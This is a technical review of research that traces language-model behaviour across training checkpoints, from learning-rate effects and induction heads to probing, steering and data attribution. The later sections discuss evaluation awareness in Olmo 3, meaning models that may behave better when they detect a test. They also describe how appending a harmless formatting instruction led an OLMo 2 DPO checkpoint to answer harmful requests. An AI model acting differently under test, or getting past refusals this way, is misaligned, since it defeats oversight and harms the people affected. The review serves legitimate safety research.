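A researcher may want to use a checkpoint from 20 billion tokens into a long run as a stand-in for a model trained on only 20 billion tokens. The learning-rate schedule makes this unreliable. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate at step t depends on the planned length of the run, T:

```
α(t) = α_min + ½·(α_max − α_min)·(1 + cos(π·t/T))
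```

Halfway through training, Pythia's learning rate is still at 55% of its peak (ignoring warm-up), whereas a run planned to stop there would already have reached its final value of 10%. The halfway checkpoint therefore comes before most of the decay, which usually brings a marked improvement. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains the improvement by comparing the loss to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the weights move along the valley but also bounce between its steep sides. Lower rates reduce the bouncing, so the loss falls.

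*EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained separately for 20 and 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints consistently did worse on both general tasks and maths. The separate models had also repeated some data, so the difference in learning rate may not explain the whole gap. But *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) also found that the best result at any given step came from the cosine schedule planned to end at that step.

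*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the gain from decay varies and tends to be larger later in training, so adding a fixed correction to the mid-run scores would not solve the problem. A better remedy is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and decay it on a separate copy whenever a finished model is needed. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes lowering the rate to zero on the copy while the main run continued unchanged. This makes checkpoints at different token counts comparable, but the decay phases take a lot of computing, about 79% of the total in the OpenEuroLLM experiments.

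The loss can also be misleading while the learning rate is constant. During training of *Daedalus-150M* (2026), the loss barely moved between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, and an observer thought the run had stalled. Nearly all the remaining improvement came after the rate began to fall. If a behaviour appears at that point, the cause may be the falling rate rather than the text the model is then training on. Mid-training often changes the learning rate and the data at the same time, and the checkpoints alone cannot show which change caused the behaviour.

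Mid-run checkpoints are still useful despite the confound. *ZEMA* (2026) points out that two runs with the same schedule can be compared at the same step. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends using intermediate checkpoints to estimate how loss depends on model size and data. Finding out when a behaviour appeared in a particular run also requires that run's checkpoints, whatever the learning rate was.

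### Memorised text and frequent facts

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test whether a model memorises text better when the text appears late in training. They expected so, because the model has had less time to work recent text fully into its internal representations. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly.

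If training order did not affect memorisation, memorised sequences would be scattered randomly through the data. The number of them in each group of 512 consecutive sequences would then follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by independent events at a constant rate. The counts for the 12B model fitted this distribution very well, both with and without duplicate documents in the training data. Biderman and colleagues concluded that order has little effect on memorisation.

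This test could miss a moderate trend, though. Suppose a group contained five memorised sequences on average, but the rate rose steadily from four to six over the run. The variance of the counts would be about 5.3 instead of the 5 expected from a Poisson distribution, a difference that is hard to see on a graph. Comparing the first and last parts of the data would be more sensitive.

Later work did find an effect of order. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen passages at different phases of pretraining in six models and found that a model can forget sensitive text that it does not encounter again. Because the researchers controlled where each passage went, this is stronger evidence about order than the Pythia counts, which come from text already in the corpus. Other results conflict. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cites one study in which models tended to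 forget early examples and another in which they memorised more at the beginning and end of training than in the middle.

Both projects advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. The *Hubble* team expects the model to forget it, while Biderman and colleagues want developers to notice unwanted memorisation before training ends. But an early check can give false reassurance. According to the notes on Pythia, the final 12B model will probably memorise the sequences that early checkpoints have memorised, but these are too small a share of everything it memorises to guarantee privacy.

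In another experiment, Biderman and colleagues examined how a model's accuracy depends on how often it has seen the relevant words. For arithmetic, they asked questions such as "What is 24 times 7?" and counted how often the first number had appeared in the training data up to each checkpoint. For trivia, they counted the training sequences that contained all the main names in a question and its answer. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, a correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after about step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent before then and in smaller models. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most and least frequent numbers also widened as training went on.

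Biderman and colleagues call this a phase change, but their measure may have made it look more abrupt than it was. They scored answers as right or wrong, and the smaller models rarely got any right. When nearly every score is zero, accuracy cannot correlate with anything, even if the probability of the right answer is already higher for frequent terms. The correlation also doesn't prove that frequency caused the accuracy, since numbers such as 2 and 10 are both common and easy to multiply. A training rerun with altered frequencies, like the one with changed pronouns, would be a better test of causation.

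### How far repeated runs agree

All of these Pythia results come from one training run per model, so they could depend on that run's random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Each new run used different starting weights and a different order of the training text, so a difference between runs cannot be attributed to either one alone.

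Average scores developed in much the same way from run to run. Models at every size began to improve after about step 1,000, and most of what they learned about grammar and word meaning was in place by step 10,000. The individual answers agreed much less. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
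```

On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, agreement between runs (κ) peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ in many of the questions they get right. The researchers suspect that early agreement was high because all the models started out choosing the same wrong default answers, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

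Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, had a sharp rise in loss during training and unusually low final accuracy. To look for earlier signs of trouble in the weights, the researchers summarised each checkpoint by statistics such as the overall size of its weights, and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. The two runs departed from the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. This would not have helped anyone stop them early, because reliably forecasting the final score required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

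Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, and developed a strong preference for male words at about the same time. The bias scores varied widely between runs, which the researchers attribute mainly to unreliable tests. For the "nurse" example, one run may therefore be a reasonable guide to when the model learns to use pronouns, but a poor guide to which pronoun it will prefer in a given sentence.

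Comparisons at the two smallest sizes need extra care because, according to the notes on Pythia, the original 14M and 31M models were trained on the deduplicated Pile, while the nine new runs at each size used the full version.

The dip that Dahiya and Blondin found appeared in all nine of the additional 160M runs they tested, with an average low of 27.7%, so it does not depend on one seed. It also appeared with different names and sentence patterns.

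### The order in which skills appear

If repeated runs of one model learn things at similar times, different models might also learn them in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion training tokens, or from all 300 billion for Pythia.

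The models first learned to copy text and answer simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. They then learned to capitalise letters and change word forms, then to translate, and finally to do harder reasoning and most of the composite tasks. Liu and colleagues compared two models by ranking the tasks in the order each model learned them and computing the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means an identical order. The result depended heavily on how they defined learning a task.

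| A model has learned a task when its accuracy first | Average correlation | Range over pairs of models |
|---|---|---|
| reaches 50% | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| reaches 80% | 0.81 | 0.64–0.93 |
| reaches 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60–0.96 |
| reaches half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09–0.87 |
| reaches 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08–0.77 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed thresholds because a model whose best score on a task is 5% reaches 80% of that best at 4%, which hardly counts as learning the task. The objection is sensible, but with fixed thresholds, all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place in its ranking. Two models that fail at the same hard tasks will correlate more for that reason alone, so part of the agreement may reflect which tasks are hard rather than when the models learn the others.

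The evidence that models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that combine them is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared after both of its components or tied with the later one. In 19 cases it appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both. Ties could easily occur because the 20 checkpoints cover a trillion tokens, which puts them about 50 billion tokens apart on average. Denser checkpoints might show that the composite task came first in some of those ties.

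### Solved problems that a model later gets wrong

A rising average score can hide losses on individual problems. When developers fine-tuned a Qwen model into the reasoning model OpenR1-7B, its score on a set of olympiad problems rose from 42.5% to 56.6%. But on 9.2% of all the problems, the original model was right and the new one was wrong, so the new model must have solved another 23.3% that the original got wrong.

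Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), who made this comparison in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, also looked for such losses within single training runs. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 maths problems, saving eight checkpoints per run. They counted the questions that the last checkpoint got wrong but an earlier one had answered correctly. According to their results table, these made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions. Their summary wrongly describes these figures as percentages of final errors, which would be about 32% and 75% for the same two results.

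The highest figure, 56.1% on GPQA, is weak evidence of forgetting. GPQA has four options per question, and the final model scored 25.3%, about what guessing would give. If eight checkpoints each guessed independently, the last would be wrong and at least one earlier checkpoint right on 65% of the questions (0.75 × (1 − 0.75⁷)). Guessing alone could therefore produce a figure this high, without the model having learned and then forgotten any answers.

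Lucky guesses are much rarer on MATH-500, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The figures there ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%. Some of these cases may also be near misses, where a slight change in the weights altered one step of a long calculation.

Another experiment suggests that the earlier checkpoints had useful abilities that the last one lacked. Li and colleagues allowed 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a maths competition. When all the attempts came from the final checkpoint, at least one was correct for 22.5% of the problems. Spreading the attempts over eight checkpoints raised that figure by more than 19 percentage points. This is a large gain, but on such a small test it amounts to only about six problems. An auditor who tests only the final model could still underestimate what a little further training might bring back.

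### Filling gaps with a new run

When the released checkpoints are too far apart, researchers with enough computing power can repeat part of the training and save more often. For its rerun of OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) for the first 37,000 steps. Researchers can test the behaviour at the few steps where both runs have checkpoints. If the scores match, the rerun is a reasonable guide to what happened between those steps in the original run, although it cannot prove that the original changed at exactly the same step.

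The official 160M Pythia model had its lowest score at step 2,000, but the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the true low point could be anywhere between them. To locate it more precisely, Dahiya and Blondin trained a new 160M model for 10,000 steps, about 7% of a full Pythia run. They saved checkpoints every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 after that, and describe them in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026). In this run, the low point came at step 2,850.

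That falls within the range for the official model, but it does not show that the official model's low point was also at step 2,850. The new model had a different seed, and its loss on held-out text differed from the official model's by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 on. The learning-rate schedule may also have differed. The new model's page lists a cosine schedule and 10,000 steps. If the schedule was planned to end at step 10,000, the learning rate had already fallen to about four-fifths of its peak by step 2,850, while the official run's was still close to its maximum.

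## Following internal mechanisms through training

The dip in the Pythia models' handling of names shows that a behaviour changed around step 2,000, but not which parts of the network changed with it. To find out, researchers can apply methods used on a single finished model, such as circuit searches and sparse autoencoders, to a series of checkpoints. The main risk is inferring causation from timing. So much changes in the first few billion tokens that a new structure and a new ability may appear together without one causing the other.

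### Induction heads

The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Take the tokens "blue seven lamp blue". An induction head makes "seven" more likely to come next, because "seven" followed "blue" the first time. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about the preceding token into each position:

| Position | Token | Information from the earlier head |
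|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none |
| 2 | seven | follows "blue" |
| 3 | lamp | follows "seven" |
| 4 | blue | follows "lamp" |

At position 4 the current token is "blue", so the induction head attends to position 2, which the earlier head marked as following "blue", and raises the logit of the token there. This works for any tokens, even random sequences that never occurred in training. It takes two layers because an attention score depends only on the two positions it compares, and without the earlier head, nothing at position 2 would indicate that "blue" came before it.

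Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes later. They followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap was under 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Heads that passed a test for induction appeared during the same period of training.

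The changes in the models' predictions also fit the proposal. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs there, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". Copying would explain why the models became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", while a general improvement would not.

All of this evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues caution that they had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so the two changes may have been less simultaneous than they look. The models may also have learned at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would allow both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context. In a note, they add that nearly all the models trained on the same tokens in the same order, which could partly explain the shared timing. However, some small models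 trained on a different dataset went through the same change.

To test for causation, they altered the architecture. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In the modified models, each key included some of the key before it:

```
k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)
```

Here s lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own value. Position 2 in the example then contains some information about "blue" without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely do, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual. Easier access to the previous token therefore makes in-context learning develop earlier. Other mechanisms could also use that access, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of induction heads.

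Removing heads from trained models does isolate their effect. In small models made only of attention layers, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the window to the end of training. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence that these heads are the main mechanism only suggestive, and they did not run the test on their largest models. The constant gap of 0.4 between the 50th and 500th tokens doesn't establish that induction heads are the main mechanism in those models either. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so a model may need further mechanisms just to maintain the same lead at the 500th.

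*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads. But according to *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, relatively little is known about how these heads emerge or why a model has more than one.

### Circuits whose heads change

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through Pythia's 154 checkpoints. One of their four tasks was the choice between "Mary" and "John" described earlier. The other three were continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he", completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and matching a verb to its subject.

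Researchers estimated the importance of every connection between components at each checkpoint, in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the network received activations from a sentence with a different correct answer.

The relevant heads emerged after similar amounts of text in models of every size. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with the 2022 results. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on the name task. Heads that lower the score of the repeated name emerged in the same period but at varying speeds. A model that could copy names before it could suppress the repeated one might well favour "John" for a while, as the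 official 160M model did at about 4 billion tokens.

Later in training, individual heads gained and lost functions. In the 160M model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Another raised the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it on. Performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout. An explanation that names particular heads may therefore be correct for one checkpoint and wrong for a later one that behaves the same way.

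Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the method for solving the name task had changed along with the heads. In the finished model, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and the name-mover and suppression heads adjust the final scores. For each step, they divided the effect of disabling the responsible heads by the effect of disabling every component that could have influenced the same point. For example, if disabling the responsible heads lowered the logit difference by 2.4 and disabling all candidates lowered it by 3, the step would score 80%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

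This is good evidence that the known method persisted, but a score of 50% leaves half of the effect unexplained. The researchers also selected heads at each checkpoint by testing for the functions they expected, so they could have missed a second method that developed alongside the first, unless it grew large enough to lower the scores.

The circuits' membership was less stable, especially in the smallest models. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Some of this variation may come from the search, because several different circuits can pass the same test, as they did in the tiny XOR network. The replacement of the name-mover head is stronger evidence of a real change, since the researchers measured the head's function directly. Tigges and colleagues caution that all four tasks are easy enough for small models and that all the models belong to one family. Harder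 tasks may allow more varied methods.

### Features shared between checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues knew from earlier work which kinds of head to look for. A crosscoder needs no such list. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes two or more checkpoints with a single dictionary of features. For two checkpoints, the computation is:

```
f  = max(0, E1·a1 + E2·a2 + b)
â1 = D1·f + c1
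â2 = D2·f + c2
```

Here a1 and a2 are the two checkpoints' activations for the same token, and f is the shared list of features, most of which are zero. The matrices E1 and E2 turn activations into features, while D1 and D2 turn features back into activations. Training adjusts these matrices and the constants b, c1 and c2 so that â1 and â2 come close to a1 and a2 while using few features. If a feature has a large column in D2 and a near-zero one in D1, the crosscoder has found it only in the second checkpoint. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce two lists of features, and the researcher would have to guess which features correspond.

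*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied this to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from several models, including Pythia. It also estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's performance of a task at each checkpoint. These are three features from one triplet, with each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
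|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The two detectors for word endings became less important. The "man" feature had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens but mattered again at the end. Three checkpoints are too few to tell whether it was absent for long or only at that moment. More generally, features for particular word fragments developed into features for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after accuracy had levelled off, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed it.

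In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also trained crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints. They report that most features begin to form around the same point in training and that more complex ones appear later.

Like other sparse autoencoders, a crosscoder only approximates the model. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, replacing the real activations with reconstructions mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2. The loss of the official Pythia-160M fell by about 1.05 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so an error of 0.2 could hide a good part of what a model learns later. Training the crosscoder to use few features can also exclude weak ones, so a feature's absence from the dictionary for an early checkpoint does not prove that the checkpoint lacked it.

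### Stages in the geometry of the loss

The local learning coefficient requires even less prior knowledge, because it describes the shape of the loss around a checkpoint without reference to heads or features. Let w* be the checkpoint's weights. Consider all the weight settings in a small region around w* whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of ε:

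```
V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ
```

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases the formula also has a logarithmic factor.) A model with two weights and a minimum at zero shows what it measures:

| Excess loss | Settings with excess loss below ε | λ | V(ε) after ε falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | disc of radius √ε | 1 | 1/100 of its former size |
| w1² | strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 | 1/10 |
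| w1⁴ | strip of width 2·ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | about 1/3 |

In the last two rows, w2 has no effect on the loss. The more freely the weights can change without affecting the loss, the lower λ is. Mathematicians call this freedom degeneracy. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights has λ = d/2.

Nobody can compute this volume for a large network. Instead, researchers let the weights wander randomly near w* and measure how far the loss rises on average:

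```
λ̂ = n·β · (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)
```

Here n is the number of training examples, and β, often set to 1/ln n, controls how far the walk can stray. The definition assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a checkpoint from the middle of training usually is not. The estimate can therefore depend on the walk's settings, and its rises and falls are more informative than its exact value.

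*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked λ̂ in a small language model and in a transformer that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Training fell into distinct periods of rising or falling degeneracy, which coincided with changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour. Researchers can therefore use the coefficient to find periods they might otherwise have skipped. But a single number cannot identify the structure that formed, and the shared timing is no better evidence of causation here than it was for induction heads.

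### Changing training to test a structure

Stronger evidence comes from preventing a structure from forming and seeing which abilities fail to develop. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) did this with BERT-style models, which learn to fill in missing words. Some attention heads in these models come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. This syntactic attention appeared abruptly, together with a steep drop in the loss, and the models' scores on grammar tests rose afterwards.

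That sequence alone would have left the same doubts as the first evidence on induction heads, so the researchers trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

```
total loss = prediction loss + μ · (attention between grammatically related words)
```

A positive μ penalises syntactic attention and a negative μ encourages it. Models that could not develop syntactic attention did not acquire normal grammatical abilities. But briefly suppressing it produced better models than unmodified training did, which suggests that it competes with other useful ways of processing text. Observing only when syntactic attention develops would have given no reason to expect this improvement.

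The penalty also affects every weight that contributes to the suppressed attention, including weights that have other uses, so some of the loss of grammatical ability could be a side effect. The results also may not carry over to models that predict the next token. Tigges and colleagues note that earlier studies of mechanisms over training, including this one, used small encoder models or toy models. The method also requires new training runs, whereas a researcher can compute λ̂ or train a crosscoder on released checkpoints.

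### Information that a model contains but does not use

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations by taking a weighted sum. Steering tests whether the same direction matters to the output, by adding it to the activations. The two can disagree even in a network with two activations, each carrying the correct answer s, which is either +1 or −1:

```
a1 = s
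a2 = s
output = 3·a1
```

A probe that reads a2 is always right, but adding 1 to a2 does not change the output. Adding 1 to a1 raises the output by 3.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares probing and steering over training. It covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000, using four kinds of task with controlled answer formats. Xun scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

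The probes scored at least 0.99 at every model size from step 1,000 on. The models' own answer scores separated right from wrong much later. In the 12B model, their AUROC began at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. To test steering, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations at one layer and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random results.

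Four of the five exceptions pushed the output away from the right answer, all in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was a positive effect in the 12B model at step 8,000, which had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48 tests, so five are weak evidence. Xun makes no claim from the positive effect but considers the early negative ones more credible because they have the same sign and occur close together in training.

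The main result is also limited because the study's earliest checkpoint was step 1,000. An untrained network already passes on information about its input, so a probe might have recovered the same variable at step 0. Without testing step 0, the study can't show that the models learned to represent the variable within 1,000 steps.

The steering test may also have been too weak to find an effect. Its standard push had a length of 1. In the 12B model, the activations' typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 over training, so the same push was about 26 times the natural size at first and less than half of it at the end. This complicates comparisons between checkpoints. Xun reports that where the standard push had no effect, pushes of other strengths had none either. But the largest effect in any model was 0.016 logits, and in the two largest models a random direction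 typically had an effect of about 0.03, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in those two models.

Xun fixed the hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules in advance. A check of file hashes showed that a Pythia-2.8B series had identical weights under different step labels. The results for the two main hypotheses, about how the onset of control depends on model size and training time, were both indeterminate. The claim that information becomes readable before it becomes usable is therefore an interpretation of the results, not a confirmed prediction.

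A replication on OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at reduced strength. It included only two model sizes, and Xun's rules limited the verdict to "weak" at best for fewer than three. The main text gives no scores for the replication. The study as a whole is a good reason not to assume that a probe's direction will control a model, but it does not show that the models did not use the variable. They may have used it through another direction or through several layers at once.

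In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B, into components at eight checkpoints each. They then selected which components to keep and removed the rest, once to reconstruct the activations and once to preserve the model's predictions. Reconstruction required 73.0% of the available components. Preserving the predictions required only 6.6%, with a 0.8 percentage point drop in accuracy. This smaller selection reproduced almost none of the variation in the activations, so most of that variation seems to matter little for predicting the next token.

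The gap between 6.6% and 73.0% depends partly on the method. Bernas and colleagues used the same penalty on the number of components for both purposes, although the two kinds of error have different scales, so a different penalty might have produced a different gap. The larger selection also preserved the predictions better, with an accuracy loss of 0.37 points. As with the methods for a single model, the result applies only to the kind of text they tested.

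### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3

The difference between containing information and using it matters for safety testing. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined this ability in six open-weight models. For the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, it compared the base model with the models after SFT, after DPO and after the final reasoning stage, called Think.

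Following earlier work, they took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the evaluator prompts from the average for the real-user prompts, which gave them a direction without writing a probe by hand or training a classifier. They then checked whether this direction could separate real user messages from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

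It could do so in the base models, and the separation improved after SFT and changed little after that. The directions from the three later stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Unrelated directions would be nearly at right angles, so the base model contains a related distinction, but SFT changed it considerably.

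The researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge whether the models' answers showed any awareness of being tested. Most did not:

| Stage | 7B: answers with any sign of awareness | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| SFT | 3.73% | 3.37% |
| DPO | 2.50% | 3.83% |
| Think | 3.23% | 6.10% |

The rise after the base stage may partly reflect longer answers, because the researchers enabled reasoning where a model offered it but had the base models answer directly. A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunities to mention a test. A prompt's position along the direction also did not predict whether the model would mention one. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six models and was mostly no stronger than for random directions.

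Heidari and colleagues steered each model by adding a vector to its activations. At full strength, the vector was as long as the model's average activation, whereas Xun's had a fixed length of 1. Steering towards the "evaluator" side raised the judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to about 0.7 for the finished 7B model and 0.2 for the 32B model. According to the abstract, the effect grows with every training stage. That matches the 7B results, but among the 32B models the effect was strongest in the base model, weakened after SFT and recovered somewhat at the Think stage.

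Even the clear 7B result has a simple alternative explanation. The direction comes from prompts about evaluators, so adding it may just make the model more likely to write about evaluation. The experiment measured what the models wrote about being tested, not whether they became more honest or cautious when they detected a test.

The direction may also separate test prompts from ordinary ones because benchmark questions differ from user messages in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched pairs make it unlikely that the direction mainly reflects such differences. However, the reported scores come from the best layer. At several layers of the Olmo models, the direction ranked the prompts worse than chance, so it was responding to something other than the intended distinction there.

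If the base model's distinction is real, its origin is still unknown. The study tested only the finished base models, but others could repeat the test on Ai2's earlier checkpoints to find out when the distinction appeared.

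## Tracing a behaviour to a training stage and its data

Checkpoints can show that a behaviour appeared between two points in training, but the data used between them may contain billions of tokens of web text or hundreds of thousands of post-training examples. To narrow the search, researchers rank those examples by an estimate of how much each one pushed the model towards the behaviour. They then remove or alter the highest-ranked examples, retrain from the earlier checkpoint, and measure the behaviour again. Without retraining, a ranking shows only that some examples resemble the behaviour, which is weak evidence that they caused it.

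### A change between two OLMo 2 checkpoints

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) went through this whole sequence with OLMo 2 7B. They could do this because Ai2 has released the model's SFT and DPO checkpoints, DPO data and training code.

Without choosing a behaviour in advance, they took random samples of real user prompts and DPO training pairs, computed how well each pair matched the change in the model's answer to each prompt, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar scores. One group showed that DPO had taught the model to use more bold text, and another showed that the model gave longer replies to short greetings after DPO. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered.

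Closer testing showed that both checkpoints nearly always refused a harmful request on its own. When the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a length limit, the SFT checkpoint still refused but the DPO checkpoint sometimes complied. Xiao and Aranguri tested 120 prompts with 100 answers each, used GPT-5-mini to judge the answers, and found that 7.63% of the DPO checkpoint's answers were harmful. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 90.6% of a sample of 500 answers. In the 32B model, the rate of harmful answers was 25%.

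This dates the change to the DPO stage. Tests of checkpoints saved during that stage suggest that the behaviour grew gradually, although they used only ten prompts. Standard safety tests could easily miss the behaviour because they usually present harmful requests without extra instructions.

### Ranking the preference pairs

The DPO data consists of 378,341 pairs of answers. For each prompt, Ai2 collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one.

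Xiao and Aranguri represented both the behaviour and each training pair as a difference between activations:

```
behaviour vector = mean activation(harmful answer) − mean activation(refusal)
pair vector      = mean activation(accepted answer) − mean activation(rejected answer)
score            = cosine(behaviour vector, pair vector)
```

Each mean is taken over the tokens of one answer, with its prompt as context. All the activations come from the SFT checkpoint, even for answers that the DPO checkpoint generated, so the differences reflect the texts and not changes in the network. DPO makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so if a pair's vector points in nearly the same direction as the behaviour vector, giving a score close to 1, training on that pair should make the behaviour more likely. A score near −1 means that training on the pair should make the behaviour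 less likely.

To get a reliable behaviour vector, they generated 8,000 harmful prompts with another model and kept the 150 that produced harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the added instruction. They averaged the vectors for these 150 prompts at layer 20. As a check, they added the average to the SFT checkpoint's activations. This raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% with the formatting instruction and had little effect without it.

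Many of the highest-ranked pairs were mislabelled. They contained a harmful request, but the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. The automatic grading produced these pairs unintentionally, possibly because it gave more credit for following an instruction than for refusing it.

### Retraining on the changed data

Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model from the SFT checkpoint with the highest-ranked pairs removed, or with the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs swapped. They compared their ranking with a random one, one from LESS (a gradient-based method explained below), and one from a language model that scored how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. The figure for the original DPO checkpoint was 7.63%.

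| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation differences | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

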